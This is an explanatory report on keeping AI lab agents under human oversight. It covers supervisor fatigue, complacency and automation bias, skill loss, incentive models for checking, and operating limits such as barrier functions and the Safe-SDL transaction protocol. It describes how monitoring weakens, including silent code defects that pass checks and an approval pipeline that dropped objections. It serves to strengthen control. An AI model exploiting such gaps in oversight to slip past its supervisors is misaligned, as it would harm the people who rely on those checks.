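When a rack jams at the A-Lab after midnight, the graduate student who gets the message has to make sense of a stopped experiment within minutes of waking. *Sleep "Fog"* describes an experiment in which nine people slept about eight hours a night for several weeks, then added pairs of two-digit numbers at intervals after waking. One minute after waking, they scored 65 percent of their best result, which was worse than their score after 26 hours without sleep. One of the researchers said in a University of Colorado Boulder statement that the effect may briefly be as bad as being legally drunk. The volunteers drank no alcohol, so that comparison depends on other studies.

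Grogginess after waking usually clears in 15 to 30 minutes but can last two hours, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*. It tends to be worse when people wake at night, from deep sleep or after losing sleep, and all three can easily apply when a call about an overnight run wakes someone.

A military exercise came closer than simple sums to the decision of whether to resume a run. Researchers woke ten junior officers at 3 a.m., after less than three hours' sleep, and gave them 15 minutes to plan a response to an enemy attack while the situation changed. Ten others slept until 7.30 and did the exercise an hour later. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (Frech, Häusser and colleagues, 2022) cites the exercise as evidence that sudden waking markedly impairs decisions. The woken officers had also slept much less, so grogginess was not the only difference between the groups.

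Frech and colleagues' own experiment was more reassuring. They telephoned about half of their 104 participants, who were students and university staff, between 2.30 and 4 a.m. and the rest between 2.30 and 4 p.m. Everyone then answered an online questionnaire that tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The people woken at night were much sleepier and reported making less effort, but they were no more prone to anchoring than the afternoon group.

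If an agent's message suggests resuming at a particular temperature, this experiment gives no reason to think that a woken researcher would stick to that number more than a rested one. But both groups showed anchoring on most of the tasks that supplied a number, so a suggested setting could sway a researcher at any hour. The participants also did not have to diagnose a fault or risk damaging equipment.

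None of these people supervised a laboratory, so applying the results to one is an inference. A researcher woken by a fault can probably free a jammed rack if the camera shows it clearly. Deciding whether to resume is riskier because the researcher must remember what happened earlier and foresee what the next steps will do. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik found that naval officers in a simulator were much worse at foreseeing important problems when short of sleep than when rested. A tired researcher could make a similar mistake by clearing the jam correctly but then restarting a reaction whose starting material has been at the wrong temperature for an hour.

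Guidance is less clear on how long the person should wait before deciding. Circadian's *Managing 24/7*, from a shift-work consultancy, advises a plant manager woken by an emergency call to wait at least three minutes, but sees little benefit in waiting more than ten. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) suggests 30 minutes where the work allows it. The longer wait better matches how long grogginess usually lasts, and many laboratories can wait that long. At the Toronto team's assumed pace of four injections an hour, it would mean two fewer injections.

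### Accident risk on night and long shifts

In *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker combined accident and injury figures from several studies of industrial workers. The risk was about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. It also rose over successive nights, and by the fourth it was about 36 percent higher than on the first. During long shifts, the risk in the twelfth hour was more than double the average for the first eight hours. Putting one laboratory worker on call for a whole week may therefore be worse than spreading the nights around, even if everyone does the same number.

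Hospital studies mostly link night work and long shifts to poorer performance. In *Not only a Problem of Fatigue and Sleepiness*, a pilot study of Italian nurses on rotating eight-hour shifts, nurses did worse on vigilance tests on night shifts than on day shifts, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for sleepiness. *Relationship between Strength and Professional Quality of Life of Nurses* cites a finding that medical staff on 24-hour shifts were 36 percent more likely to make a serious error than colleagues on 16-hour shifts.

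In *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, hospital staff who worked more than six on-call shifts a month had 87 percent higher odds of reporting a medical error, with a plausible range of 16 to 202 percent. People who work more shifts also have more opportunities to make errors, so fatigue may explain only part of the difference.

Fatigue researchers have studied hospitals and transport far more than research laboratories. A supervisor at home has less to do than a nurse on a ward and can often go back to sleep, which probably lowers the risk. But the supervisor may also have no colleague nearby to notice a mistake.

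### Limits on working hours

US nuclear power plants show how detailed a fatigue rule can be. The rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2008 applied to operators, security staff and others whose work affects safety. Its main limits were:

- 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days;
- a break of at least 10 hours between work periods, or 8 when a crew was changing schedules;
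- a break of at least 34 hours in any nine-day period;
- a minimum number of days off, which depended on the job and the length of the shifts.

A plant could exceed the limits only if a shift manager decided that doing so was necessary for safety or security and a supervisor assessed the worker face to face. Workers could declare themselves too tired to work, and the plant then had to assess them.

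Even these limits leave gaps. Someone who gets up an hour before a 16-hour shift will have been awake for 17 hours when it ends. By that point, some participants in Williamson and colleagues' study performed as they had at the drink-driving limit. The rule also let plants exclude from work hours any unscheduled help given from home, such as advice by telephone, if it took no more than about 30 minutes during a rest break. A laboratory that copied this exemption would not count a ten-minute login at 4 a.m. as work, although it interrupts sleep and may involve the most important decision of the night.

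US federal workplace law has no closely comparable limit on working hours in research laboratories. The federal laboratory standard deals with exposure to hazardous chemicals. European Union law generally requires 11 hours of rest a day and caps the average week at 48 hours, but it allows exceptions for people who control their own time, which may include some researchers. Neither the US standard nor the EU law was written for people who supervise robots from home at night.

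A laboratory would mostly have to write its own rule. It could bar anyone who has been awake for more than 16 hours from approving an irreversible step. That limit is close to the threshold in the two-week experiment and is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that it is the right cut-off for laboratory decisions. After any night call, however short, the laboratory could also give the person a later start and no critical approvals the next morning.

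### Waiting until morning, sharing the night and taking naps

The simplest remedy is to postpone the decision until someone is rested. A laboratory can decide before the campaign which faults may wait and what state the samples should stay in. At four injections an hour, holding a run from 3 a.m. to 8 a.m. would mean 20 fewer injections, as many as the whole Toronto campaign used, but the lost instrument time may be less harmful than spoiling the samples. A qPCR reaction in mid-cycle or a culture that is overheating cannot wait, so those runs need an automatic response or a person who is already awake.

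Kovac and colleagues suggest staggering sleep so that somebody is always awake for critical tasks. Two laboratories in distant time zones could do this without night shifts if the remote supervisor knows the equipment and can reach someone near it. In a single building, the person who stays awake still gets tired and needs someone to take over.

Supervisors who share the night must hand over to each other, and a tired person may leave something out. Kovac and colleagues recommend checklists and a second person's check for critical tasks soon after waking, and both would suit a handover too. The outgoing supervisor could record the last confirmed state of the samples, any limits changed during the shift and any unexplained faults. The incoming supervisor could then compare this record with the instruments before accepting responsibility. A short restart checklist, prepared in the afternoon,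 also spares a groggy person from remembering the steps.

Naps reduce sleep loss but can leave people groggy if a fault wakes them. Kovac and colleagues mention an aircraft accident that killed 158 people. The captain had taken control after a cockpit nap that did not follow the procedure for length and timing. A planned nap before a delicate step, with half an hour to wake up properly, is much safer than dozing while responsible for answering an alarm.

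*Duration of sleep inertia*, a review for the European aviation safety agency (EASA), named short naps, light and caffeine as the most promising ways to limit grogginess after waking, but found no studies that tested them in aircraft. Caffeine works best when a person drinks it before a short nap, which is little use to someone who hopes to sleep all night. Firefighters have also tried running to the car or opening its windows to let in cold air, but there is little evidence that either helps.

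### Fatigue sensors

Some researchers are trying to detect fatigue automatically. In *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021) trained software to recognise a vigilance decrement from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. They tested it on people and a task that were not in its training data, as a laboratory would have to do with a new supervisor. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on impaired and unimpaired periods, was 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a further test, it did better than chance for 9 of 14 people.

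Suppose the software correctly classifies 64 percent of both impaired and unimpaired periods, and a supervisor is impaired in one period out of ten. In 100 periods, it would catch about 6 of the 10 impaired ones and raise false warnings in about 32 of the other 90, so only about one warning in six would be correct. Supervisors would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The software detects a decline during a task, but Kamrud and colleagues note that sleepiness can produce different brain signals.

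Cameras that track the eyes and face would be less intrusive than a cap of electrodes. *Machine Learning Models for the Classification of Sleep Deprivation Induced Performance Impairment* used eye and face measurements to classify people as normal or impaired during 25 hours awake. A system trained on people staring at a reaction test might misclassify a researcher who looks away to check another screen.

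For now, a laboratory can learn more from recording when the supervisor last woke, how long they slept and how many calls they answered that week than from using sensors. This record would show most of the known risks and would also be useful after an accident. *Fatigue*, an editorial in a journal of occupational medicine, points out that there is no equivalent of a blood alcohol test for fatigue after an injury, so investigators have to infer its role from details such as time awake and recent sleep.

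## Why reliable systems are checked less

Even a well-rested supervisor may skip a check because the last hundred plates were fine. The supervisor has learned that the equipment usually works and has found something else to do.

### Complacency, automation bias and justified trust

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. A researcher who stops opening the camera images from a liquid handler is complacent. Automation bias means accepting an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An example is a researcher who opens the images, sees foam and still accepts the agent's diagnosis of a software fault. More frequent checks would help with complacency but do little for automation bias, because the researcher has already seen the evidence and given it too little weight.

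The vigilance decrement can occur without automation, and a break relieves it. A complacent supervisor can return from a break fully alert and still trust the robot as much as before.

Justified trust is hard to tell apart from complacency, because in both cases the supervisor rarely checks. Whether checking so rarely is justified depends on how often the system fails and how much harm a missed failure would do.

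### When checking less becomes a mistake

Suppose a plate is faulty with probability p, a check finds the fault with probability q, and finding it saves an amount L. If each check costs k, it is worth making when:

p × q × L > k

Suppose a check takes $2 of a researcher's time and finds 80 percent of faults, and a faulty plate would waste $500 of later work. The check pays for itself if more than one plate in 200 is faulty. If the robot spoils only one in 1,000, checking 1,000 plates costs $2,000 and saves $400 on average, so it is rational for a supervisor to check only a few.

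If the plate holds an irreplaceable sample worth $50,000, the same check is worthwhile even when only one plate in 20,000 is faulty. Checking rarely is a mistake when another check would save more, on average, than it costs. A supervisor can make this mistake without noticing, because nobody knows the exact fault rate.

A run of 100 plates without a fault is statistically compatible with a fault rate of almost 3 percent, although it may feel like proof of reliability. It would take about 600 faultless plates in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 200. Only plates that somebody examined count towards this total, so if the checks have lapsed, an absence of reported faults is weak evidence that the robot is reliable.

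The record can also go out of date. A liquid handler that dispensed water accurately for a year may do badly with a viscous sample, and an updated agent may make different mistakes from the old version. Occasional random checks can reveal that p has changed, so they are useful even when the formula doesn't justify them.

### Experiments with steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

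For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures. This group included people whose routine was constantly poor, so predictability seems to have mattered as well as quality.

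When monitoring was their only task, with no steering or fuel to manage, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that people with several tasks shift their attention away from a task that seems not to need it. Many laboratory supervisors have several tasks, since they analyse data or plan the next campaign while the robots run. A laboratory could relieve the supervisor of other work during a step that can't be undone.

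*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to find out how the degree of automation affects people's performance. The degree rises when a machine takes over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or more of any one stage. Johnson (2025) summarises the result as a trade-off in which more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people become less aware of what is happening and worse at recovering from a failure. A laboratory that measures only its daily output would notice the improvement at once, but might not discover these problems until something broke.

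Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, and they would instead base design principles on observations of complex systems. An agent that coordinates a dozen instruments is probably closer to these systems than to a desktop simulation. The meta-analysis therefore gives laboratories good reason to test how well their staff recover from failures, but they can't use it to predict how large the loss will be.

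### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained decades earlier why recovery might get worse. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator is left to monitor the system and to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.
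2. The operator therefore takes over mainly when something has gone wrong. Such situations call for unusual actions, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average and less busy.
3. Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may perform like a novice.
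4. Knowledge of the process also fades. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute.
5. It takes time to understand the current state of a process. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it. Someone who has to intervene suddenly must decide with much less information.

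Automation leaves people the hardest cases and removes the practice that prepared them to handle those. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

If a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't verify each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. QuEra's laser tuning shows a partial way around it. Nobody could have checked each of the 12,500 settings, but the team could measure the finished laser with a separate instrument.

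Losing physical skill probably matters less in a laboratory than in a chemical plant or a cockpit, because many experiments can wait while a person thinks. Losing knowledge is the more serious problem. QuEra's recovery program handled all 43 of the laser's spontaneous jumps, so the specialists lost 43 chances to practise. They would still have to deal with a hardware failure, which Claude could not diagnose.

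Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, and that the next generation could not be expected to have their skills. A chemist who has pipetted viscous samples for years will probably recognise foam as the cause of an error code, but a new student who has only supervised a liquid handler may not. Laboratories that automate now can draw on people who learned at the bench, which may make supervision look easier than it will be in ten years.

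Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller may keep correcting for a change, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. In a laboratory, an agent might keep adjusting its settings to compensate for a slowly blocking needle. The results would look normal until the needle blocked completely, so the supervisor would have no reason to investigate before then.

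### Confidence after missed defects

Aircraft simulations and process plants are quite different from language-model agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who oversaw a coding agent. In preliminary interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said they checked the system's work at first, then handed the job over once it seemed to be doing well. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

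The main experiment had 36 participants, all of whom knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible defect that made the supplied automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

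In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but often these extra checks could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the faulty version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant.

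If a laboratory robot has diluted a sample incorrectly, reading the plate again will give the same wrong concentration and may make the supervisor more confident in it. A reference sample of known concentration, diluted by the same robot in the same run, could expose the error.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were also more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. A laboratory might therefore learn more by asking supervisors what they checked than how sure they are.

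Skill at the underlying work helped, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, but one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people check more carefully, and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

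The evidence for this result is thin, since the 11 tasks came from only six people. Some defects were also much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants fixed roughly 40 percent of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round. If scrutiny had merely worn off, the success rate after a correct program should have returned to about 40 percent, but it was 9 percent, so chance or some other feature of that order probably contributed.

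The participants had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more on a serious task. A scientist whose own samples are on the plate would probably care more. But these programmers could test an idea in seconds, while a laboratory supervisor may need another sample and several hours to do the same.

After seeing how their first three programs had done, participants fixed 51 percent of silent defects in the second round, up from 28 percent. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but they aimed them better and interpreted the results more accurately. Their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have helped, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

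### The cost of paying for attention

Someone who knows that an agent can fail may still have little reason to check it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School developed an economic model of this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to ensure consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

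Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a more general version. An AI system makes an error with probability p. A person chooses how much effort e to put into checking, which costs the person c(e) and catches an error with probability q(e). The final result is correct with probability:

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the employer can't observe effort and pays an amount R for each correct result. A person who makes no effort still gets paid whenever the AI is right. Extra effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong, so the benefit of trying a little harder is proportional to p. A self-interested person increases their effort until that benefit equals the extra cost:

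R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′ and c′ are the increases in detection and cost from a little more effort. Yin and colleagues use a simple version in which q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the required payment is R = e/p. If the amounts are in dollars, catching 80 percent of errors takes effort worth 32 cents. To make that effort worthwhile, the employer must pay $8 per correct result when the AI fails one time in ten, $80 when it fails one time in a hundred, and $800 when it fails one time in a thousand.

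Yin and colleagues prove that any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the results, however elaborate, needs ever larger payments as p approaches zero. Their solution is to pay a bonus for catching planted errors, so that the reward depends on how often the employer plants errors instead of how often the AI makes them.

The dollar amounts shouldn't be taken literally, because few laboratories pay people for each correct plate and scientists have reasons other than money to want valid results. But the same logic applies to time, since checking that almost never finds anything takes hours away from papers and grant applications. The conflict is probably strongest when a technician watches another group's campaign, because the technician does the checking and the other group suffers the loss if an error is missed.

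An experiment by Dell'Acqua, described in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, suggests that people respond to these incentives. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of differing quality to help them assess résumés. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the worse AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, stayed more alert and improved with practice.

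According to Wharton's summary, an organisation might rationally respond by delaying its use of AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know where to look. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They found that people made less effort when an AI prediction was confident, and that the best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones.

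This would suit a laboratory well if the agent could recognise its difficult cases. The foam incident at Genentech suggests it may not always do so, because Claude treated a physical fault as a software fault and carried on. A laboratory can rely less on the agent's judgement by deciding in advance that certain materials and steps always go to a person, however confident the agent is.

### Skill loss and practice without automation

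Higher pay can't restore a lost skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who hand work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build knowledge. Beginners may never acquire the expertise needed to step in.

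The paper argues a position using other people's studies. Some of its evidence is far from laboratory work, such as programmers' reports of their own declining attention and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The argument that skills fade is plausible, but these sources don't show how quickly a chemist would lose the ability to diagnose a failed assay.

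A mathematical model in *The Institutional Window* (2026) shows how the problem could grow with reliability. It credits the central result to Singh and colleagues. The share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from failures, and γ is the rate at which their skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people must handle half of all cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time. If it fails only 1 percent of the time, they must handle 91 percent, which would defeat much of the purpose of automation.

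That extreme figure rests on assuming that people learn only from the AI's failures. If checking a correct result teaches even a tenth as much as diagnosing a failure, the required share at a 1 percent failure rate falls from 91 to about 48 percent. If both teach equally well, the required share stops rising with reliability. Someone who prepares a dilution series by hand practices pipetting whether or not the robot would have made a mistake, so the model probably exaggerates how much manual work a laboratory needs.

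Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. A laboratory could have each supervisor prepare and analyse one plate by hand every month, using a cheap dye, though nobody has established that once a month is enough. Comparing that plate with the robot's would also check the robot's work.

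To teach supervisors to diagnose unfamiliar faults, which pipetting practice won't do, a laboratory could replay stored runs and ask them to work out what went wrong. The Toronto team has already built a simulated instrument that replays its measurements to an agent, and a similar one could train people. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that faults which develop over time need a simulator that also changes over time. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general strategies, such as how to isolate the instrument causing a problem.

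Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that supervisors record their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer is less likely to sway them. At Carnegie Mellon, a researcher could have looked at the first dye curve and decided whether to keep it before reading the agent's verdict. Managers could also drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and give oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the result. Software could track whether people are spending less time on reviews, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

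Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired or unskilled supervisor may not be able to use a better explanation.

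### When fewer faults outweigh weaker checking

A laboratory manager could accept all of these arguments and still prefer the reliable system. If it makes far fewer errors, more careless checking may do no harm overall. The number that matters is the share of runs with an undetected fault, which is p(1 − q), where p is the fault rate and q is the share of faults that people catch. A new system is better on this measure if:

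p_new × (1 − q_new) < p_old × (1 − q_old)

The figures below are invented to show how this can go either way.

| Arrangement | Faults per 1,000 runs | Share caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot, careful checks | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| Much better robot, weak checks | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| Much better robot, no checks | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| Somewhat better robot, weak checks | 20 | 40% | 12 |

The much better robot has a tenth as many faults as the old one, so fewer get through even though its supervisors catch less than half of them. If the supervisors stopped checking entirely, no more faults would get through than with the old robot. With the somewhat better robot, more faults get through than with the old one, because it has 60 percent fewer faults but supervisors miss six times as large a share of them.

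These totals treat every fault as equally harmful. Bainbridge argued that automation tends to remove the easy problems and leave the difficult ones, so the faults missed with a better robot may do more harm. If each did twice as much damage as a fault missed with the old robot, the three faults missed with the much better robot would do as much harm as six of the old ones, which is more than the five missed before.

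Faster work also changes the comparison. Suppose the old robot completed 100 runs a week and the much better one completes 1,000. With weak checks, missed faults would rise from one every two weeks to three a week, even though each run is safer. The lower error rate per run is still an improvement for research data, but the number per week matters more for chemical spills, so the laboratory would need better protection than it had with the old robot.

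A manager can use a robot's logs and repair records to estimate how often it fails. The share of faults that supervisors catch is harder to estimate, because nobody records the ones they miss. To measure it, the laboratory would need someone else to thoroughly examine a random sample of the runs that supervisors passed.

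## Setting limits on what the agent may do

Since supervisors miss some faults, a laboratory also needs to restrict the harm an agent can do unnoticed. It does this with operating limits, which are stated bounds on the values, methods, materials, quantities, times and combinations that an agent may use. A limit has to be specific enough for software to check, such as "heat by no more than 5 °C per minute" rather than "heat gently".

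### Kinds of limit

Seven kinds of limit cover most of what a laboratory needs:

1. Numerical range: a centrifuge may spin at 500 to 4,000 revolutions per minute.
2. Rate of change: a tube furnace may warm by no more than 5 °C per minute, because faster heating can crack its ceramic tube.
3. Approved methods: a mass spectrometer may run only the methods on a list that its staff have tested.
4. Material and time budgets: a campaign may use 50 millilitres of solvent and six hours of instrument time.
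5. Conditions on the current state: a pipette may enter a well only if the lid is off and the well holds enough liquid.
6. Forbidden combinations: a pump may not send an oxidising acid to a waste bottle that contains organic solvent.
7. Triggers for asking a person: the agent must ask if a reagent's certificate doesn't state its concentration.

Software can check a range from the command alone, but checking a condition on the current state also requires an up-to-date record of the equipment. Google's VERID system keeps this record as a digital twin, a software model of every plate, tip and volume on the robot's deck. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to lower all eight tips of a pipetting head into a trough of dye. The simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0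 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The same command would have been fine with a slightly longer trough. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead.

Triggers for asking a person are harder to write because the agent has to recognise that it lacks information. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a synthesis that calls for 120.5 millilitres of a reagent. If the bottle's certificate gives a concentration of 0.48 moles per litre, that volume delivers the required 0.058 moles and the run can go ahead. At 0.20 moles per litre, it delivers only 42 percent of the target, so the plan is wrong. If the certificate gives no concentration, somebody needs to measure it. The volume is the same in all three cases, so a limit on volume can't distinguish them.

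Zhang and colleagues built 102 test cases of this kind from 34 published syntheses and asked AI reviewers to approve, ask or reject. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone averaged 59.4 percent across the three correct answers. ChemTriage, which makes the model link each requirement to a laboratory record, averaged 70.8 percent on the same cases. ChemTriage never rejected a plan that the records didn't contradict, but it approved the plan with the missing concentration after its first screening stage failed.

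A committee of specialist models did worst, partly because of the software that combined their outputs. This software discarded any objection that the models had not tied to a record in the right format, and approved the plan if no objections remained. When the researchers replayed one case, this rule turned a rejection into an approval. A laboratory should set the opposite default, so that the software sends a question to a person when a check fails or returns nothing.

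### Why permitted commands can be dangerous together

Suppose a laboratory gives an agent a heater and a vessel that can withstand an absolute pressure of 4 bar, about four times atmospheric pressure. It sets four separate limits:

- heater temperature between 20 and 120 °C;
- valve open or closed;
- water or acetone as the solvent;
- vessel no more than 90 percent full.

The agent half-fills the vessel with acetone at room temperature, closes the valve and heats the acetone to 100 °C. Every command is within its limit. But acetone boils at 56 °C in an open vessel, and in a closed one its vapour builds up pressure. At 100 °C the vapour exerts about 3.7 bar and the trapped air about 1.5 bar, for a total of about 5.2 bar, well above what the vessel can withstand. The same commands with water would produce only about 2.3 bar.

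The separate ranges miss a joint condition, which applies whenever the valve is closed:

p_vapour(T) + p_air × (T / T₀) × (V₀ / V_T) ≤ 0.8 × p_max

Here p_vapour(T) is the solvent's vapour pressure at temperature T, and p_air is the air pressure when the valve closed, in this case 1 bar. T₀ is the temperature when it closed. Both temperatures are in kelvin. V₀ is the initial gas space, and V_T is the smaller space left after the liquid expands. The pressure limit p_max is 4 bar, and the factor of 0.8 leaves a margin. For the half-full vessel of acetone, the condition allows heating to about 75 °C.

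The fill level matters too. Acetone expands by more than a tenth between 20 and 100 °C, so a vessel that starts 90 percent full would run out of gas space, and the pressure would then rise very steeply.

Tightening one of the separate ranges would be clumsy. A maximum of 75 °C would make the half-full vessel of acetone safe but would also stop the agent from boiling water. Keeping the valve open would prevent pressure from building up, but hot acetone would release flammable vapour into the room.

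The order of commands also varies. If the agent heats the vessel with the valve open and then closes the valve, "close valve" becomes the dangerous command, although it looks harmless and has no numerical value to check. The software therefore has to work out the state each command would produce and check that state against the joint condition.

Nobody can list every bad combination of settings in advance. A procedure with 12 settings has 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. A condition on a physical quantity such as pressure covers many combinations at once, including some that its author never thought of. But the pressure calculation assumes that nothing in the vessel reacts, so its result will be too low if the contents generate gas or heat.

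### Safe-SDL and barrier functions

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework that researchers at several Chinese institutions published in February, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the problem that a machine can execute a correctly written command and still produce a dangerous physical result. *SafeLab* found a similar gap when it tested five robot-control systems in simulated laboratories on liquid handling, operating instruments and rearranging glassware. In each kind of task, the share of attempts that succeeded safely was more than 30 percentage points below the overall success rate.

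Safe-SDL starts by defining an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system may operate. If x is the laboratory's state, including its temperatures, pressures, positions and materials, the domain is the set of states that satisfy every limit:

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m

The pressure condition fits this form if c is the calculated pressure minus 3.2 bar.

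Checking that a state is allowed doesn't ensure that the next one will be. A vessel at 74.9 °C is within a 75 °C limit, but it may be heating too fast to stop in time. Safe-SDL therefore uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the system among them, the controller limits how fast h can fall:

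dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The system may therefore approach the edge of the safe region quickly when it is far away, but it must slow down as it gets close, and at the edge h may not fall any further. If the system starts inside the safe region and always satisfies this condition, it stays inside.

The controller needs a model to predict how h will change. Safe-SDL assumes one of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) describes what the system does by itself and g(x)u describes the effect of a control setting u. When the agent requests a setting, the controller applies it unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise applies the nearest setting that does.

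For the acetone vessel, suppose that warming the vessel and its contents by 1 °C takes 1,000 joules, and that it loses 1 watt for every degree above a room temperature of 20 °C. With heater power u in watts, the model is:

dT/dt = [u − (T − 20)] / 1,000

For a 75 °C limit, take h = 75 − T and α(h) = 0.002h, with time in seconds. Since h falls exactly as fast as T rises, the condition becomes:

u ≤ (T − 20) + 2 × (75 − T)

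If the agent keeps asking for 100 watts, the controller responds as follows:

| Temperature | Highest safe power | Power applied |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 105 W | 100 W |
| 65 °C | 65 W | 65 W |
| 75 °C | 55 W | 55 W |

At 75 °C, the 55 watts exactly replace the heat that the vessel loses, so the temperature stops rising.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a reaction in the vessel steadily releases 30 watts of heat that the model leaves out. The controller reduces the heater's power too late, and the temperature settles at 90 °C. By then the pressure is about 4.3 bar, more than the vessel can withstand, even though the controller has followed its formula correctly. Many reactions also speed up as they warm, so a real overshoot could be larger.

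If the reaction releases more than 55 watts at 75 °C, even switching off the heater won't keep the temperature below the limit. Safe-SDL requires that a safe setting exist for every state in the safe region, and here there isn't one. The laboratory would need active cooling, or a separate limit on how fast the agent adds reagents.

### The transaction protocol and its evidence

Safe-SDL prevents some of these situations by checking an operation before it starts. Its protocol, CRUTD, borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, in which a set of changes either goes through completely or not at all. The initials stand for create, read, undergo, test and do:

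1. Create: the agent submits the change it wants, along with its reasons.
2. Read: the software reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. Undergo: a simulation runs the operation, including the states between start and finish.
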